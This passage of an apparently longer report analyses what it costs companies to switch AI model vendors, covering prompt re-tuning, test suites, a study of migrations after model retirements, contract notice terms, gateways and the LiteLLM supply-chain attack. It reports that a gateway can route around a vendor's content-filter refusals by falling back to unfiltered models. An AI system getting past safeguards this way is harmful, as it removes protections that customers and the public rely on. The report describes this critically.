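A company choosing a new model will naturally first try its existing prompts on each candidate, which is unfair to the candidates because those prompts were written for the old model. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) ranked models before and after tuning a prompt for each, and found that the two rankings agreed only weakly. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that better prompts changed the models' order on five of seven benchmarks.

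A customer that skips this work will therefore tend to overrate its current vendor and think itself more locked in than it is. But a customer that does the work has to do part of the work of switching before it knows whether the switch is worthwhile. A company may have to spend weeks finding out whether its threat to leave over safety is credible.

The application also needs an evaluation suite, its own set of test cases for deciding whether a model does the work well enough. Tests written around one model can penalise another for giving a correct answer in different words, and automated grading is less reliable than many buyers probably assume. Verint faced this problem when Claude 3 Haiku, which it used in a question-answering product that handles 5.3 million chats a month, approached retirement. Casey and colleagues began with eleven candidates that had passed the company's checks on privacy,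 bias, cost and similar matters. They compared each with the old model on correctness, style, speed and how often it declined to answer.

The team compared each automated grader's verdicts with human judgements on a sample of answers before relying on it. On Verint's own questions, a widely used measure of correctness accepted an estimated 69% of the wrong answers, and the team's best grader accepted 38%. The team accounted for these error rates when comparing candidates and rejected any whose apparent improvement might have come from bad grading.

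Verint replaced Anthropic's model with models from two other vendors, using Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. Qwen's estimated accuracy was 9.8 points higher than the old model's on Verint's own questions and 6.4 points higher on a public set, and it was also cheaper and faster. A newer Claude model was the most accurate of all, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region Verint serves.

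The old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on the new models. The team tried rewriting it manually and with two automated tools for Nova 2 Lite, and none of the results was clearly better than the original. Adapting a prompt therefore doesn't always help much, at least for a task as contained as answering questions from supplied documents. Verint was also replacing Claude 3 Haiku, which was about two years old, so the new models could lose some performance by using the old prompt and still be better overall. A customer leaving over safety might be giving up the best model on the market, and would then have no such margin.

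### What staff have to relearn

Staff who write their own prompts have adapted to the old model too. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture using one of OpenAI's image models. People using the newer DALL-E 3 came closer than people using DALL-E 2. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts. When software rewrote people's prompts, 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage disappeared.

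The experiment suggests a company could judge a new model too harshly if its staff keep using it like the old one. But it also suggests staff can adapt fast, since the participants didn't know which model they had and most finished in under half an hour. Learning where a model makes mistakes in insurance claims or intelligence reports surely takes longer than learning to describe a picture, because a mistake in a report may not be visible.

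### What companies say about switching

In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of that 47%, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model, 36% said it took more than a month, and 13% said it took almost no effort. For 55%, the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either reworked the application after performance dropped or returned to the original model.

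VentureBeat runs conferences on this subject, and its samples may be small. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports 101 self-selected respondents for the June round of VentureBeat's survey on coordinating agents. If the October round was about the same size, the figures on swaps come from fewer than 50 people. The survey also counted any replacement, including a newer model from the same vendor, which probably requires less rework than changing vendors. Some companies went back to their original model, which would defeat the purpose of leaving over safety.

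Executives often underestimate the work of changing AI vendors. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, reports a survey of 542 US executives and decision-makers by Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. Of the respondents, 89% believed they could change AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% within a day. Among the two thirds who had tried to move between AI platforms, 42% described a smooth transition, while 58% said the move had failed or had taken significantly more effort than expected. An executive who believes the company could leave in a month has little reason to prepare, so this overconfidence may itself weaken exit leverage.

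In the same article, Zapier advertises its product as a way to swap models without rebuilding, so it benefits from a finding that migration is painful. The 58% also combines migrations that failed with those that worked but were harder than planned, and the difference matters to a customer deciding whether it can leave.

In an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, more than seven in ten said switching from their main AI provider would be challenging, according to CIO Dive. Yet 73% said their companies intentionally used several AI vendors. IBM found that this usually had more to do with practical circumstances, such as old systems, than with strategy. Only 9% of companies had an excellent understanding of what they depended on. IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, presents greater control over AI systems as the answer.

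None of the three publishers had a commercial reason to find that switching is easy. Their results do fit the company studies, in which switching took weeks or months and usually succeeded, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### How much of the work AI can do

These difficulties may be shrinking. Sobrado (2026) argues in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* that painful migrations used to let software vendors get lazy, and that customers can now bargain harder because AI does the tedious work. Coding agents are good at much of this work, such as finding every request to the old model, changing its parameters, rewriting the tool descriptions and rerunning the tests. Kim found that 43% of the model-related code changes in the open-source sample credited an AI coding assistant, although the credit doesn't show how much the assistant did.

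The best evidence on the effort of moving prompts comes from Amazon. In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) automated this work for prompts that extract details such as colour or screen size from product listings. They divided each prompt into its meaning (what counts as a colour, for instance), the required output structure, and the message format the model expects. They kept the meaning, which carried over reliably, and changed only the other two. Their software reads a description of the new model and proposes a prompt. It rejects any version whose output breaks the required format and scores the rest on a small set of examples. Most runs settled on a prompt within 8 to 13 attempts.

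The resulting prompts were about as good as those written by experts. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the old prompt scored 75.1% on a measure that combines how many details the model found with how many it got right. The automated version scored 76.5% and the experts' version 76.6%. Human effort fell from about 60 working days per model to two, and the whole process took between one and six days. The 60-day figure is the same for all five models listed, so it looks more like a planning estimate than a measurement. The new prompts also cost more to run on some models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose by 0.6 points and the cost of each request roughly tripled. Since the old prompt was never far behind, a customer in a hurry could have switched first and improved the prompts later.

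The opposing view is largely right about engineering but less convincing about deciding whether the result is good enough. An AI tool can keep revising a prompt until the tests pass, but someone has to know that the tests measure the right thing. When three of Verint's developers graded the same answers, they disagreed about whether an answer was complete if it omitted a deadline the customer hadn't asked about. A company must settle such questions itself, and it must also negotiate the new contract, approve the vendor's security and retrain its staff.

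### An illustrative estimate

This invented example shows roughly where the money goes. A retailer's customer-service agent handles 200,000 chats a month. It has 30 prompts, 15 tools, one fine-tune and 500,000 stored documents averaging 1,000 tokens each. A day of professional work costs $1,000. The retailer also has 150 support staff, at $40 an hour, who take over chats the agent can't finish. The day counts for prompts come from Venkataraman and colleagues, and the other day counts are guesses.

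| Item | By hand | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and output formats | $5,000 (5 days) | $1,000 (1 day) |
| Prompts | $60,000 (60 days) | $2,000 (2 days) |
| Tool calls and harness | $30,000 (30 days) | $10,000 (10 days) |
| New fine-tune, including $5,000 of computing | $20,000 (15 days) | $15,000 (10 days) |
| Re-encoding the documents | $3,000 (3 days) | $1,000 (1 day) |
| Updating the tests and grading answers | $25,000 (25 days) | $25,000 (25 days) |
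| Six hours of training for each of the support staff | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Running the new model beside the old one for a month | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Contract and security review | $20,000 (20 days) | $20,000 (20 days) |
| Total | $219,000 | $130,000 |

Re-encoding costs only $65 in computing fees at the higher of OpenAI's two prices, so the table leaves it out. The cost of the month of parallel running is based on 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per chat, at the prices Marshall gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

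AI tools cut the first five items by about three quarters, from $118,000 to $29,000, but the total cost falls by only about two fifths. Testing, training, parallel running and approval make up more than three quarters of what remains. The retailer spends $20,000 a month on its model, so the cost of switching falls from eleven months of that spending to six and a half.

A slightly worse replacement model could cost the retailer almost as much as the migration. If the new model passed one more chat in a hundred to the support staff, they would handle 2,000 extra chats a month. At $5 each, that would add $120,000 over a year. Even if the retailer used AI tools for the migration, its threat to leave would then be credible only if escaping the vendor's conduct were worth more than $250,000 to it over that year.

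## What 5,139 code changes show about forced model migrations

The retailer in that estimate chose to change models, but often the vendor makes the choice. Vendors regularly retire old versions of their models, shutting them down permanently so that every request to them fails. The customer then has to do some of the work of switching, and could move to a competitor at the same time. In September 2026 Kim published a study of what developers did when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired the model they were using.

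### How Kim found the migrations

Kim searched GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, for saved changes to projects, called commits. Each commit has a date and a short message. Kim combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate" and found 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026. Kim then compared these with the vendors' published shutdown dates and kept the 5,139 whose messages described moving away from a listed model. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

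A keyword search like this catches many irrelevant commits. Two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the matches and agreed that only 62% were migrations. Many of the others updated a list of available models, and some moved a project *to* the model in question. False matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it, so counting every match would overstate how many developers migrated before the shutdown.

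Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by the share that the two readers judged genuine. This raised the estimated share of migrations that came after the shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. As an illustration with invented rates, take 100 commits, of which 28 came before the shutdown and 72 after. If 40% of the early ones and 70% of the late ones were genuine, about 11 early and 50 late migrations would remain, making the late share 82%.

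### Timing and notice

The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the vendor announced it. Developers who missed the shutdown date were slow to migrate, with only 9% of late changes made within a week of it and 55% within three months.

How much warning a customer gets depends on which company sells the model. The table compares the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS (*Model lifecycle*). The AWS policy covers models added since 7 September 2026.

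| Seller | Usual minimum notice | Shorter notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews, no minimum if safety or compliance requires speed |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None stated |
| Google Cloud | No fixed period; sets the date after releasing the next stable version | None stated |
| Microsoft | 60 days, with a retirement date normally 18 months after launch | 30 days for previews, less for security or compliance problems |
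| AWS | 6 months for most models | 45 days for some models |

Vendors sometimes give less notice than they used to, or less than they promise. Anthropic gave about six months for Claude 3 Opus in June 2025, but has given between 60 and 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months. It promises six months for generally available models, with an exception for safety or compliance, and did not say in its notice whether the exception applied. One thread on OpenAI's community forum is a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice". A customer that depends on six months' warning would be safer with that period in its contract.

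Developers who had longer notice tended to move earlier. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of migrations came after shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, and about 13% of migrations came after shutdown. Kim's regression implies that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly 60%.

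The Assistants API result probably understates how many developers migrated late. OpenAI shut the service down on 26 August 2026, and Kim collected the data about a month later, too early to capture most late changes. Across all the retirements, only 27% of late changes arrived within a month. If the same holds here, the late share would eventually reach about 37%, still far below 89%. Leaving the Assistants API also required rewriting code rather than changing a name, which may have encouraged developers to plan.

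Without that one service, the pattern is fairly loose. Two OpenAI preview models each had about six months' notice, yet their late shares before Kim's correction were 59% and 97%. Nearly all the short notices were Anthropic's, so it's hard to separate the effect of notice from other differences between the vendors. Still, it would be surprising if an extra ten months of notice made no difference.

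A firm date also seems to matter. Google published an "earliest" date for retiring Gemini 2.0 Flash, later set a firm one, then postponed it by two months. Developers made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model, with no rush around any of the dates. After three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, first-week fixes were 25 times the earlier weekly average.

### Late changes and broken applications

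A commit after the shutdown date doesn't prove that the application had stopped working. Of the genuine late migrations the two researchers read, 40% were repairs to a live product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some applications were probably not in use.

Others may have been running normally through a cloud company with a later shutdown date. Anthropic closed Claude Sonnet 4 on its own service on 15 June 2026, but according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* the model ran on Amazon's Bedrock until 14 October. A Bedrock customer that changed models in August would count as two months late in Kim's data even if none of its requests had failed. Sonnet 4 accounts for about two fifths of the Anthropic commits Kim used to compare notice periods, though it isn't known how many of those projects used Bedrock.

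Some sellers also redirect requests to a newer model. When Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, it made the old name point to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The same month, Microsoft moved customers with standard deployments of some GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. Customers who had opted out of the move found that their applications stopped working. Redirection avoids an outage, but the customer may end up running a model it has never tested. A hospital that approved a model after reading its safety evaluations would need to know that the model had been replaced, and would then have to read the new model's evaluations.

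Applications can also fail without anyone noticing. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the code hid the error by returning an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. One application for identifying animal breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's AI analysis had failed for weeks before its developers found out. A customer that doesn't notice its model has disappeared is unlikely to notice a change in how the vendor tests its models.

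### How much code changed

The amount of new code depended heavily on what developers had built. Kim classified applications by the code the commits changed, so the categories are approximate.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or other tool use | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
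| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Only 62 of the migrations involved fine-tuned models. Among the migrations that the two researchers had confirmed, Kim found medians between 224 and 411 lines for the three heavier types. The gap between these types and the prompt-only applications, at 7 lines, is therefore more reliable than the exact figure for each type. Owners of agents had more to do than owners of simple applications but were about as likely to be late.

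Line counts leave out most of the work in a careful migration. Checking thousands of the new model's answers, retraining, contracts and security reviews may each take weeks and add nothing to the code.

Many developers seem to have skipped checking how the new model performed. Only 8% of the commits changed a prompt, and 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests. Some teams may have tested elsewhere, but others presumably changed the model name without testing. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), said it was "impossible to prevent regression on 100% use cases/prompts", especially when developers had tuned the prompts to an older model's quirks. A six-line change could therefore be easy to make but cause problems later.

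Kim also checked for abstraction layers, meaning shared code or a gateway that handles all of an application's requests to models. Projects that already had one added a median of 20 lines, while projects that built one during the migration added 164. But projects with no layer added only 8, probably because many of them were small, so the figures don't show that a layer saves work overall.

An existing layer didn't make developers act earlier either. Before correction, 70% of migrations in projects with a layer came after shutdown, compared with 72% in projects without one. A layer reduces the number of places developers have to edit, but they still have to read the retirement notice. Experience didn't help much. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the median delay after shutdown fell from 45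 days to 22.

### Where developers went

Kim could identify the new model in the 2,236 cases where the commit message named it. About 8% of these migrations changed vendor, and another 16% added a second vendor while keeping the first. Most of the rest stayed with the vendor that had retired their model. Whether or not the message mentioned a failure, 7% changed vendor. Among developers who moved before the shutdown, 13% changed vendor, compared with 7% of those who moved after it. Kim treats these two rates as equivalent, but developers with more time may be more willing to compare vendors.

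The true share of departures could be higher than 8%, because Kim's search found only commits that named the retired model. A developer fed up with one vendor might write "switch to Gemini" without saying what the project used before. Another might hurriedly switch to the vendor's successor model, then leave two months later. The search would miss that departure because the commit would name the successor.

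Staying with the same vendor is also the easiest option. Every replacement Anthropic recommends is another Claude model, and OpenAI recommends its own models too. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes a tool that migrates a project to the recommended replacement. A customer who stays usually keeps the same account, contract and message format.

Even so, a model's retirement should be one of the cheapest times to leave a vendor, because the customer has to pay for a migration anyway. The retailer in the earlier example would spend $130,000 to change vendors with the help of AI tools. If moving to its current vendor's next model would cost $60,000, leaving would cost only $70,000 more. A customer with a complaint about safety conduct therefore has more exit leverage in the months before a retirement than just after moving to the successor. Anthropic currently promises most of its models about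 a year on the market, so these opportunities may come fairly often.

For customers with fine-tuned models, the advantage of staying may disappear. OpenAI stopped new customers from creating fine-tunes through its self-serve platform in May 2026, and existing customers lose that ability on 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned model shuts down along with its base model, so a customer that wants to train a replacement may have to find another supplier even if it is happy with OpenAI.

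### Notice and wind-down periods in contracts

A customer that leaves over safety faces at least as much work as one whose model retires, and it can't use the vendor's own successor. Standard contracts give it little time. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement let a customer terminate if an update materially reduced what the service could do, but the customer had to decide within five business days and then give 30 days' written notice. Five days is hardly enough to find out whether another model works, and few developers in Kim's study had moved within about a month of an announcement.

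Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, let the customer leave at any time and for any reason. Anthropic can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Because a customer on those terms can already leave over safety, it would gain less from a safety clause than from a wind-down period that requires the vendor to keep supplying the same model while the customer moves.

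The clause should also fix the price, because sellers can charge customers more for delaying. AWS warns customers to expect higher prices for many older models on Bedrock after the first three months of the notice period. The clause should set a firm end date, because Google's movable one had little effect on developers. It should also let the customer stop sooner, since a customer who complains that the model is dangerous to use won't want six more months of it.

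Kim's median of 158 days measures how long developers took to move, which may be much longer than they needed. The Pentagon took seven months and Tursio a couple of months for its first migration, so six months seems a reasonable starting point for a customer with agents or fine-tunes. A simple application would need far less time. The customer can also start testing alternatives during the period the vendor has to correct the breach, which is 30 days under Anthropic's terms.

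A wind-down period somewhat weakens the financial threat, because the vendor keeps earning. In the example at the start, each departure cost the vendor $6 million in profit. A six-month wind-down at full price reduces that to $4.5 million, so twelve such customers, instead of nine, would have to leave to outweigh a $50 million change in conduct. The customer may still prefer the clause, because its threat to leave isn't very credible if leaving would shut down its own helpline.

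These findings come from public code, much of it probably written by individuals or small teams. More popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time, but popularity on GitHub doesn't show whether a project has a paying customer or a legal department. Large companies may be less likely to miss a deadline, because they may have staff who watch for retirements and some can buy more time. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements with a model's maker. But large companies also have slower approvals and more systems to change, so they may not be more likely to leave a vendor. Verint did change vendors when its model approached retirement, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often large companies do this.

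Kim's 8% is useful as a rough baseline for how many customers change vendor when they have to migrate anyway and have no particular complaint about the vendor's safety conduct. The low departure figures don't show that developers are indifferent to safety, because a developer who accepts a model's retirement has not had to tolerate a concealed incident or a broken safety commitment. Retirement is an inconvenience, and the vendor's next model may be better tested than the old one.

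## Gateways and other ways to build software for any model

Leaving a vendor is easier for a few months when it retires a model, but it may do something a customer objects to at any time. Many companies therefore try to keep leaving easy all the time by building software that works with any vendor's model, which engineers call model-agnostic architecture. As the Pentagon found, building software that can switch models is much easier than showing that the organisation itself can switch.

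### The parts of a portable application

Vendors expect requests in different formats, so developers often write for one format and let other software translate. Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format if the developer changes the web address, the access key and the model name. But Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* presents this as a way to test Claude, and the translation loses some features. The service ignores most unsupported settings, including one that forces tool calls to follow an exact structure, without returning an error. It also moves instructions from the middle of a conversation to the start.

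A gateway can do this translation for a whole company. It sends each request to a chosen model and can try another if that one fails. A customer can rent a gateway from a company such as OpenRouter or run its own with open-source software such as LiteLLM. The customer can also write fallbacks into the application with a library for building AI software, such as LangChain. Vonk (2026), in *Dependency only becomes lock-in when you cannot switch*, describes switching as a renovation when the code calls the model in forty places, and as a setting when every call goes through one place.

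The customer also needs a version of each prompt for each model. The versions can share most of their content, as Amazon's experience suggests, but when the returns policy changes, the customer has to update every version.

For tools, the usual standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. A small program called a server presents a tool, such as a retailer's order database, and describes what the tool does and which inputs it needs. Any application that follows the protocol can then call the tool, so the retailer writes the connection once instead of once per vendor. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. By then, according to Model Context Protocol (2025), it had 10,000 active servers and worked with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as well as Claude. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as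 the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The consulting firm BCG suggests that companies require such protocols in their contracts. But MCP standardises only the connection, so a new model may still pick the wrong tool.

The customer should own its harness too. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, compares renting a harness from a vendor with using Oracle's databases. Oracle supported SQL, a standard language that other databases also use, and added PL/SQL, an extension that worked only on Oracle. Companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and had to rewrite them if they left. Messer is an AI entrepreneur with a stake in the argument, but the comparison seems apt because a customer's most valuable work may be in the part it can't take to another vendor.

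To be able to repeat a fine-tune elsewhere, the customer should keep its training examples and a record of how it prepared them.

Finally, a customer can keep an open-weight model as a backup. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy and no vendor can switch that copy off. Verint chose one, Qwen3-32B, for most of its work. BCG warns that open-weight models also make customers dependent on a particular version, a tuning process, the computers that run the model and the team that operates them. A customer running its own copy also has to supply safeguards that a vendor would otherwise provide, so an open-weight backup is better protection against losing a vendor than against an unsafe model.

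### One request after a vendor is cut off

Suppose a shopper asks the retailer's customer-service agent to replace a broken kettle. The agent sends the conversation through OpenRouter, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its first choice and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback. OpenRouter recommends this pairing as a starting point. Anthropic's own service is down that morning.

OpenRouter first looks for another provider of the same model, such as a cloud company. It prefers providers that are cheaper and have had no significant outage in the past 30 seconds. A provider charging $1 is about nine times as likely to get the request as one charging $3. If one of them can still supply Claude, the shopper won't notice any change.

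If a gateway sends a request to Claude by another route, a customer leaving Anthropic over safety would still be using Anthropic's model. OpenRouter does this by default and chooses by uptime and price, not by safety conduct. The customer has to remove Claude from its list of models itself.

If no provider can supply Claude, OpenRouter tries GPT-5.4 mini, but only because the retailer listed it as a fallback. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the retailer pays the price of whichever model answers, and the response identifies that model. If the last model on the list fails too, the retailer gets an error. An untested fallback could easily fail, especially if the developer lists fallbacks in Anthropic's request format, which doesn't allow separate settings for each model.

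If GPT-5.4 mini does answer, perhaps within seconds, the gateway has worked as intended, but the agent may have promised a refund that the retailer doesn't offer. OpenRouter acknowledges that a bad answer never triggers a fallback if the response is marked as successful, and advises customers to check responses themselves.

OpenRouter treats a refusal by a model's content filter as a failure, like an outage, and suggests switching to an unfiltered model. A customer that chose its first vendor for its careful safeguards could therefore lose those safeguards on the requests that trigger them.

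A customer that uses a gateway still has to agree data terms and handle security reviews itself. The kettle conversation may include the shopper's name and address, and the retailer needs a lawful basis for sending them to whichever company's model answers. The retailer can restrict the gateway to companies it has approved, but OpenRouter warns that this leaves fewer fallbacks. A bank that has approved only two vendors can switch only between those two, even if the gateway offers models from many more.

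Buying through a gateway may leave the customer with no vendor contract to terminate. Orrick, OpenRouter's law firm, promotes access to more than 400 models without "renegotiating contracts" in *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026). A customer using the gateway's account has probably negotiated no safety terms with the vendor. If the customer leaves, the vendor may see a little less traffic from the gateway and never learn who left or why. A customer that connects its own vendor account to the gateway avoids this problem.

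### Why tests matter more than the gateway

A gateway saves roughly the work of changing parameters and output formats, which the retailer estimated at $5,000 at most. Updating the tests and grading the answers cost at least five times as much, and much of the other switching work depends on them. Without tests, an AI tool that rewrites prompts has no measure of which prompts work better, and the customer can't estimate how much worse the alternative model is.

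Even without a gateway, a company with good tests could ask a coding agent to find and change all forty calls to the old model, probably within days. A gateway would let a company redirect its traffic in minutes, but without tests the company wouldn't know whether the new model worked well enough to justify switching. Vonk observes that people who say they can switch within a day usually mean only that the call to the new model works within a day. This may partly explain why Kim found that developers with a shared layer migrated about as late as those without one.

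Even companies that buy automatic routing have to judge the answers. Tetrate sells a router that picks a model for each request. Varun Talwar, its chief technology officer, told Marshall that customers first try it with one team, then make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

A gateway helps with testing because it can record real requests, which make better test cases than invented ones. A customer concerned about safety should also test with harmful requests and attempts to manipulate the model, to compare the vendors' safeguards.

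### A switching drill

A company can find out whether it is able to leave by moving real work to a second model and measuring the result. The retailer could do it in five steps:

1. Shadow traffic: for two weeks, the gateway copies a tenth of the chats to the second model. Shoppers see only the current model's answers, and the second model uses simulated tools so that it can't issue a second refund. At 10 cents a chat, about 10,000 chats cost $1,000.
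2. Comparison: the retailer runs its evaluation suite, and staff grade pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They look closely at cases that went from right to wrong. Engineers then fix the prompts and repeat the comparison.
3. A small live share: the second model serves 5% of shoppers for a month. If staff normally take over a fifth of all chats, 10,000 live chats are enough to measure a change in that rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. That is just precise enough to detect the one-point rise in the earlier estimate.
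4. Full cut-over: every chat moves for a week, and engineers disable the first vendor's access keys. This exposes connections that people have forgotten, such as an embedding model or a content filter.
5. A record: the retailer writes down the working days, the bill, the faults and the change in quality. It can then go back to the first vendor or stay with the second.

A customer's claim that it could leave is harder for a vendor to dismiss if the customer has a dated record of a drill in which it worked for a week without the vendor's model. If the customer has no record, the vendor may reasonably suppose that the drill went badly or never took place. The record goes out of date as models, prompts and tools change, so the customer has to repeat the drill, perhaps once a year.

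The drill pays some of the switching cost in advance. Afterwards, the retailer would have done everything in its $130,000 estimate except train its support staff and run both models for a month, so switching would cost another $56,000. Leaving would then be justified if escaping the vendor's conduct were worth at least $176,000 over the first year, down from $250,000 before the drill. The threshold falls by less than a third because the slightly worse model would still cost the retailer $120,000 a year. The drill also barely changes the vendor's calculation, since the retailer spends only $240,000 a year on the vendor's model.

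### The cost of staying portable

Software that works with every model can't take full advantage of any one of them. For example, vendors offer prompt caching, which reduces the charge for parts of a prompt that repeat from one request to the next, but Anthropic doesn't offer it for requests in OpenAI's format. Vendors also set different minimum prompt lengths, which LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* lists as 1,024 tokens for OpenAI and 512 for some recent Claude models. A prompt below the minimum doesn't get the discount, and the customer sees no error.

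If half the retailer's input tokens earned a 90% caching discount, its monthly bill would fall from $20,000 to $12,800. A portable design that gave up caching would lose those savings, which come to $86,400 a year, more than the $74,000 of preparation that the drill completes.

Some gateways preserve special features by passing requests to the vendor unchanged, but this can conflict with switching vendors. *Adopt the gateway without rewriting Anthropic code*, a guide from the gateway company Orq.ai, explains that setting up fallback models turns off the direct connection to Anthropic. A customer may therefore have to choose between the feature and the fallback for each application.

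Portable software also needs upkeep every year. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the lasting session between an application and a tool, and *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) described what developers would have to change. A month later, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, listed agent identity and enterprise-grade security among their priorities.

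Vonk, who runs a small site on one vendor's model, decided a gateway wasn't worth maintaining because he doesn't switch. He keeps his instructions in ordinary text files he could take elsewhere. He recommends a gateway as an inexpensive safeguard for several teams or an application the public relies on. That distinction seems sensible, though a small company would still benefit from some tests.

### Depending on the gateway

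A gateway is one more company or program that can fail. OpenRouter was down for about 50 minutes in August 2025 because of a database fault, and customers with no other route would have lost access to every vendor at once.

A gateway can also change owners. On 19 August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) confirmed that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy it. At the time, OpenRouter handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026) announced that the purchase was complete on 10 November. Neither company published a price, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at about $1.3 billion earlier in the year.

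OpenRouter promised to keep the same product and said its neutrality "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company". There is no sign so far that Stripe has interfered with routing. But Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* points out that Stripe already provides payment services to model vendors, so it is now on both the selling and buying sides. OpenRouter also had a tie to a vendor before the sale, since Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) lists a venture arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company, among its investors.

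How much this matters depends on how easily customers could replace OpenRouter. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that routing may become a commodity, in which case customers could switch gateways easily. A customer that uses only the basic routing can already do this, but one that also keeps its prompts, spending limits and logs in the gateway has created a new form of lock-in for itself.

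A security breach is a more immediate danger, because a gateway often holds the access keys for every vendor a company uses. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python software. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. The attackers compromised the scanner, then obtained the login needed to publish new versions.

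The malicious code apparently searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while Snyk puts it at about three hours. Snyk also reports around 3.4 million downloads a day, which averages out to roughly 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, although many would have been of older, safe versions. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either bad version to replace every password and key on the affected systems.

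Customers who had set their software to use only an earlier version of LiteLLM were safe, as were users of its hosted service and official packaged image. Fixing the version in this way and keeping a separate, tested connection to each vendor are inexpensive precautions. The standby vendor's key should also be kept out of the gateway, or one theft could force the customer to replace both vendors' keys on the same day.

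### Cloud marketplaces

Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure also work as gateways, since each sells several vendors' models through one account. Bedrock, for example, offers both Claude and OpenAI's models. This is probably the easiest way for many large companies to get a second model, because the cloud company has already passed their security review and signed a contract with them.

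But the same model can behave differently depending on where the customer buys it. Bifrost, another gateway, passes instructions it doesn't recognise to Anthropic's own service but by default drops them without an error when Claude runs on Vertex, Bedrock or Azure. Retirement dates can also differ, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.

A marketplace mainly makes it easier to leave a model vendor, and may make it harder to leave the cloud company. The customer's documents, access controls and logs are likely to be in the same cloud account, and the customer may have promised to spend a minimum amount there in return for a discount. The customer's contract is with the cloud company, so a safety clause may have to bind a reseller that doesn't train or test the model.

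In principle, the cloud company could press the vendor on its customers' behalf, and it has far more business at stake than any one customer. But it may not want to, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A customer that wants to be able to leave both the cloud company and the model vendor should therefore run at least one drill with a model from outside its cloud account.

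## Keeping a second supplier: IBM, Microsoft and today's AI customers

A customer can run a switching drill to find out whether it could leave its supplier now, but the result goes out of date, so some buyers keep a second supplier ready all the time. Computer makers did this long before anyone sold AI models, and the best-known case is IBM's first personal computer.

### The second maker of IBM's processor

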